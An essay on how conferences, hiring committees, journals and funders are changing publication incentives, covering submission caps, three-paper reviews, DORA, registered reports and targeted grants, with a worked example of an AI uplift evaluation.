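Conferences have limited submissions mainly to protect their reviewers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limits each author to five papers for its 2027 meeting. Authors must give their names, make their papers public and record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that the two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each and that it was reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665 submissions.

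Submissions to STOC doubled despite the cap, though they might have grown even more without it. Submissions to two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew less, by 50% and 66%. This comparison doesn't suggest that the cap worked, but STOC's deadline fell later in a year when AI was rapidly getting better at proving theorems, which may explain some of the difference.

ICLR introduced a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, but fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before. Its organisers said they found it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but worried that a lower limit would hurt junior members of large groups. In simulations by Arbuzov and colleagues, the caps that conferences have adopted barely changed the number of submissions and did not improve the selection of papers.

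Much of the growth in submissions comes from people whom no submission cap would affect. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers on language processing, reports in its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) that 38% of about 17,000 submissions came from authors with no available publication record. ICLR tried to deal with this by allowing new authors only one paper without a qualified reviewer among its authors. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that this rule blocks 3.6% of submissions and saves about 4% of reviewing hours. ICLR acknowledges that the rule also gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell or trade "gift authorships" on papers they didn't work on.

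Any cap on submissions per author is somewhat unfair when papers have co-authors. Suppose the limit is five and a professor has written six papers, each with a different student who submitted nothing else. Whichever paper the conference rejects, a student loses their only submission because of the professor's total. *Dissecting Submission Limit in Desk-Rejections* (2025) proves that with more than three authors, no system can guarantee that authors lose papers only for their own excess submissions. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (2026) proposes a quota that takes co-authorship into account.

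Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review has required each submission either to come with a qualified person willing to review or chair, or to enter a lottery for any spare capacity. Authors therefore have to supply some of the reviewing work their submissions create, and a group that splits one paper into three has to find three times as much. The rule favours people who already know qualified reviewers, so the organisers plan a mentoring scheme for those who don't.

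STOC's video has a similar effect, since two thin papers need two recordings. It also tests whether the authors understand their work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch it, but allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on the theory blog Computational Complexity, warns that this could hurt people who aren't native English speakers, and that the cap could hurt students with busy advisers. Authors will not get decisions until February 2027, so nobody can yet say whether the accepted papers are better.

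Submission limits have spread beyond conferences. The preprint server that most machine-learning researchers use tightened its limits in October 2026, after monthly submissions doubled in two years to 40,363 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The American Journal of Political Science followed with a cap in November (*New AJPS Submission Cap Policy*, 2026). All these rules limit the demands on reviewers' time, but they do little to change what hiring committees reward, and an author who reaches one venue's limit can submit to another.

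### Reading three papers

Hiring committees could remove more of the incentive by refusing to consider long publication lists. A group of theoretical computer scientists has proposed that candidates choose at most three works dated July 2026 or later for committees to consider, plus any number of earlier ones. The group also wants committees to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand those works, for example through a blackboard talk. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) supports the idea and asks why it took AI to make the field put quality first. As a department chair, Fortnow asked each candidate to upload a single paper, but was not sure that colleagues always read it.

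The practice of judging researchers on a few selected papers is older in Europe. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, reports that every hiring committee they sat on asked for three papers, although only one or two of the jobs they applied for did. German and Dutch funders also look at a short selection, and the European Research Council looks at up to ten. Huiberts argues that under this rule a new paper is worth writing only if it is better than the researcher's third-best paper, so splitting work into more papers or rushing them out no longer helps. Huiberts has had stable employment while publishing about one paper a year, which shows that such a career is possible, but researchers whose slow projects failed may have left research, so their experiences are less likely to be reported.

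The argument also leaves out luck. Suppose a job goes to anyone with at least one outstanding paper, and a researcher has three years for either two slow projects or six quick ones. If each slow project has a 40% chance of being outstanding and each quick one 10%, the slow plan succeeds 64% of the time and the quick plan 47%. If the chance for each quick project rises to 16%, the two plans are about equal. A three-work rule therefore favours slow research only when extra time improves a paper a lot and the committee can recognise the improvement.

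TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) describes a related change at a machine-learning journal. From January 2027, authors will have to explain how each paper fits their broader research agenda, and an automated system will interview some of them before review. For ten submissions headed for rejection, one editor had invited the authors to discuss their work, and most could not answer basic or technical questions about it, according to TMLR's blog. The editor chose papers that already looked weak, so the result is weak evidence about submissions in general. Asking for an agenda could discourage opportunistic papers, but it could also discourage a useful one-off test that a regulator needs and that fits no one's research agenda.

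### Signing a declaration

Thousands of organisations have signed the 2012 San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), promising not to use journal-based measures, such as impact factors, as a substitute for judging a researcher's work. The 2022 agreement of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) goes further, committing members to rely mainly on qualitative judgement, supported by metrics. Many funders have also introduced narrative CVs, in which applicants describe their main contributions in prose instead of listing every publication.

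An institution's signature on DORA shows that it has adopted the declaration, but doesn't show that its decisions have changed. Most of the promotion policies that Lim and colleagues studied still included publication numbers, years after DORA appeared. In Huiberts's experience, someone on the committee was always still counting papers and checking conference rankings, but a reminder that the institution had signed DORA usually silenced them. It is unclear whether that person then voted differently.

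Narrative CVs let researchers include a safety tool or a confidential report that a publication list would omit. They also take longer to read and favor people who write well about themselves. AI has made persuasive prose easy to produce, and Fortnow already finds recommendation letters harder to interpret because AI seems to have written many of them. A committee that distrusts the prose may go back to counting publications.

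In 2020 two Chinese ministries told universities to stop paying cash for individual papers, and to judge researchers by a few representative works instead of by totals in international indexes. Formally, this removed one of the strongest financial incentives to publish anywhere. Chinese output in international journals kept growing, but that doesn't prove the reform failed, because research spending was growing too, the pandemic began in the same months, and papers already under way took years to appear. Universities could also have kept rewarding papers through promotion. A fair test would compare universities that had paid large bonuses with similar ones that had paid little, before and after 2020.

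### Accepting a study before it has results

A registered report goes to reviewers twice. They first judge the question and the method, before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan or justify any departures from it. Reviewers check this at the second stage.

Registered reports show the clearest measured difference of any reform here. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. Psychologists are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so the ordinary literature must be missing many negative results or presenting some as positive. But the format may not account for the whole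 gap, because many registered reports repeat earlier studies and researchers may choose the format for ideas they already doubt.

A safety researcher who suspects that a popular safeguard doesn't work would benefit from such a promise, because NeurIPS sets a high bar for negative results. The format would also suit uplift studies, whose designers have to settle the method and wait for ethical approval anyway. It is a poor fit for quick experiments on models, because the model could be superseded during the months of review before the first run. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by registering the procedure and applying it to whichever model is newest when they start.

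Tests of defences are harder to pre-register. A good attacker adapts to the defence, so fixing the attacks in advance could guarantee a weak test. A pre-registered plan could instead fix the attackers' time, budget and access, and define what counts as a break. Machine-learning researchers have tried pre-registration at NeurIPS workshops, but it has not become a normal way to publish at the main conferences.

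The format also wouldn't make slow projects any faster. A researcher who needs three papers in three years would still have time for only two such projects. It would help more if committees gave credit when a journal accepted the plan.

### Paying for chosen topics

Funders can also leave the assessment criteria unchanged and fund the topics they want studied. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how biomedical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health set aside money for particular topics. Myers found that it took substantial funding to get a scientist to move even slightly away from earlier work. But the targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, whose work may have more than repaid the extra cost.

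A simple calculation shows why the sums get large. Let B be what a grant is worth to the researcher, s the cost of changing subject, a the cost of applying and p the chance of winning. Applying is worthwhile if

B > s + a/p

Suppose changing subject costs a researcher the equivalent of £100,000 and applying costs £10,000. To attract a newcomer, the grant must then be worth more than £200,000 if one applicant in ten wins, but only £120,000 if half do. A funder can therefore attract newcomers by asking for short first-round proposals and improving the odds, as well as by offering bigger grants.

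Changing topics may be easier in machine learning than in biomedicine, where a new subject can require new animals and equipment. The quick growth of research on emergent misalignment suggests that many safety researchers can switch topics within a year. An image-classification group would have more difficulty starting a biological uplift study, because it would need to find biologists, participants and an ethics board.

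The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, announced in 2025 with £15 million, is one of the larger attempts to pay for chosen safety topics. It offered grants of up to £1 million along with computing power. A list of funded projects cannot show how many recipients would have done the same work anyway. The institute could find out by comparing the later work of applicants who narrowly won a grant with that of applicants who narrowly missed one. Longer grants that tolerate failure, like those in biomedicine, address a different obstacle by giving researchers time without choosing their subject.

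Even a well-targeted call for proposals can produce papers that nobody uses. If a funder asks for "new methods of evaluating biological risk", applicants will reasonably propose a new method and a paper about it. The funder could instead base the call on a specific decision. For example, it might explain that a company's release team must decide by 1 June whether to put an extra filter on biology questions, and that the team would add the filter if the model raised beginners' success rate by at least 10 percentage points. The funder would pay for a sound test and a short report by that date, whatever the result. A paper would be welcome but optional, and the grant could cover the time to write one, because university researchers will still need publications.

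### One evaluation under three rules

Suppose a university team accepts that commission and spends 18 months on an uplift study. The study finds that the model raises beginners' success rate by 3 points. The company gets a confidential report, and the team submits a public version without the hazardous details. In the same time, the lead researcher could have finished three quick benchmark projects. As in the earlier example, the uplift study has a 0.4 chance of publication, and each benchmark project has a 0.6 chance.

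For the three-work review, suppose a committee scores each of the researcher's best three works on a 10-point scale. The current three score 6, 5 and 4. The evaluation would score 8, and each quick paper would score 4.

| How the researcher is judged | Credit for the evaluation | Credit for three quick projects |
|---|---|---|
| Paper count | 0.4 expected papers | 1.8 expected papers |
| Fractional count, with eight authors on the evaluation and three on each quick paper | 0.05 | 0.6 |
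| Three-work review | 4 extra points if the committee can read and judge it; otherwise none | None |
| User-based review | One decision about a safeguard informed | None |

Under a paper count, the evaluation would have to count as four and a half papers to match the quick projects, so even double weight would leave it far behind. Fractional counting widens the gap because it penalises the large team the study needs. The three-work review reverses the ranking, but only if the committee is allowed to see the evaluation or can judge it from the public version, and if at least one member appreciates a careful study with an undramatic result.

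In a user-based review, the people facing a decision say whether the work was useful to them. The release team had written down a 10-point threshold for adding the extra filter, so the evaluation earns full credit even though the company leaves the filter out, because a result of 15 points would have led the company to add it. But if the company launches in month 15, the report arrives three months late and is much less useful. The evaluators therefore have a strong reason to finish on time, and possibly to run a smaller study.

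That could be a mistake, because usefulness and soundness need separate judges. If about 30% of volunteers succeed, a study with 100 people in each group has a 95% margin of error of roughly 13 points. A measured rise of 3 points would be compatible with a true change of anywhere from −10 to +16 points, so the study could not rule out a rise big enough to call for the filter. With 400 people in each group, the range would be about −3 to +9 points, which is narrow enough to rule out such a rise. A release manager in a hurry might accept the smaller study, but a competent peer reviewer would object.

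Users can also be bad judges of their own needs. A company that wants to launch may prefer an evaluator who sets easy tests, and then praise the report as invaluable. The company could also set the threshold so high that no plausible result would reach it. Researchers who depend on a user's testimonial may avoid awkward questions, much as embedded assessors have reason to protect their access. Officials may give no credit for work on dangers they haven't thought of, which is what worried Wei Dai about problems that are hard to explain. A friendly manager can claim that a report influenced a decision that had already been made.

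The funder can prevent some of this by having the user record the decision, the date and the threshold before the study begins, and by asking an independent expert whether the threshold is reasonable. It can pay the same for welcome and unwelcome results, and consult both the company that wants to launch and someone who would suffer if the decision were wrong, such as a public-health agency. It can also keep part of its budget for research that has no user yet. Each of these safeguards takes time, and counting papers became attractive because the people involved have little of it.
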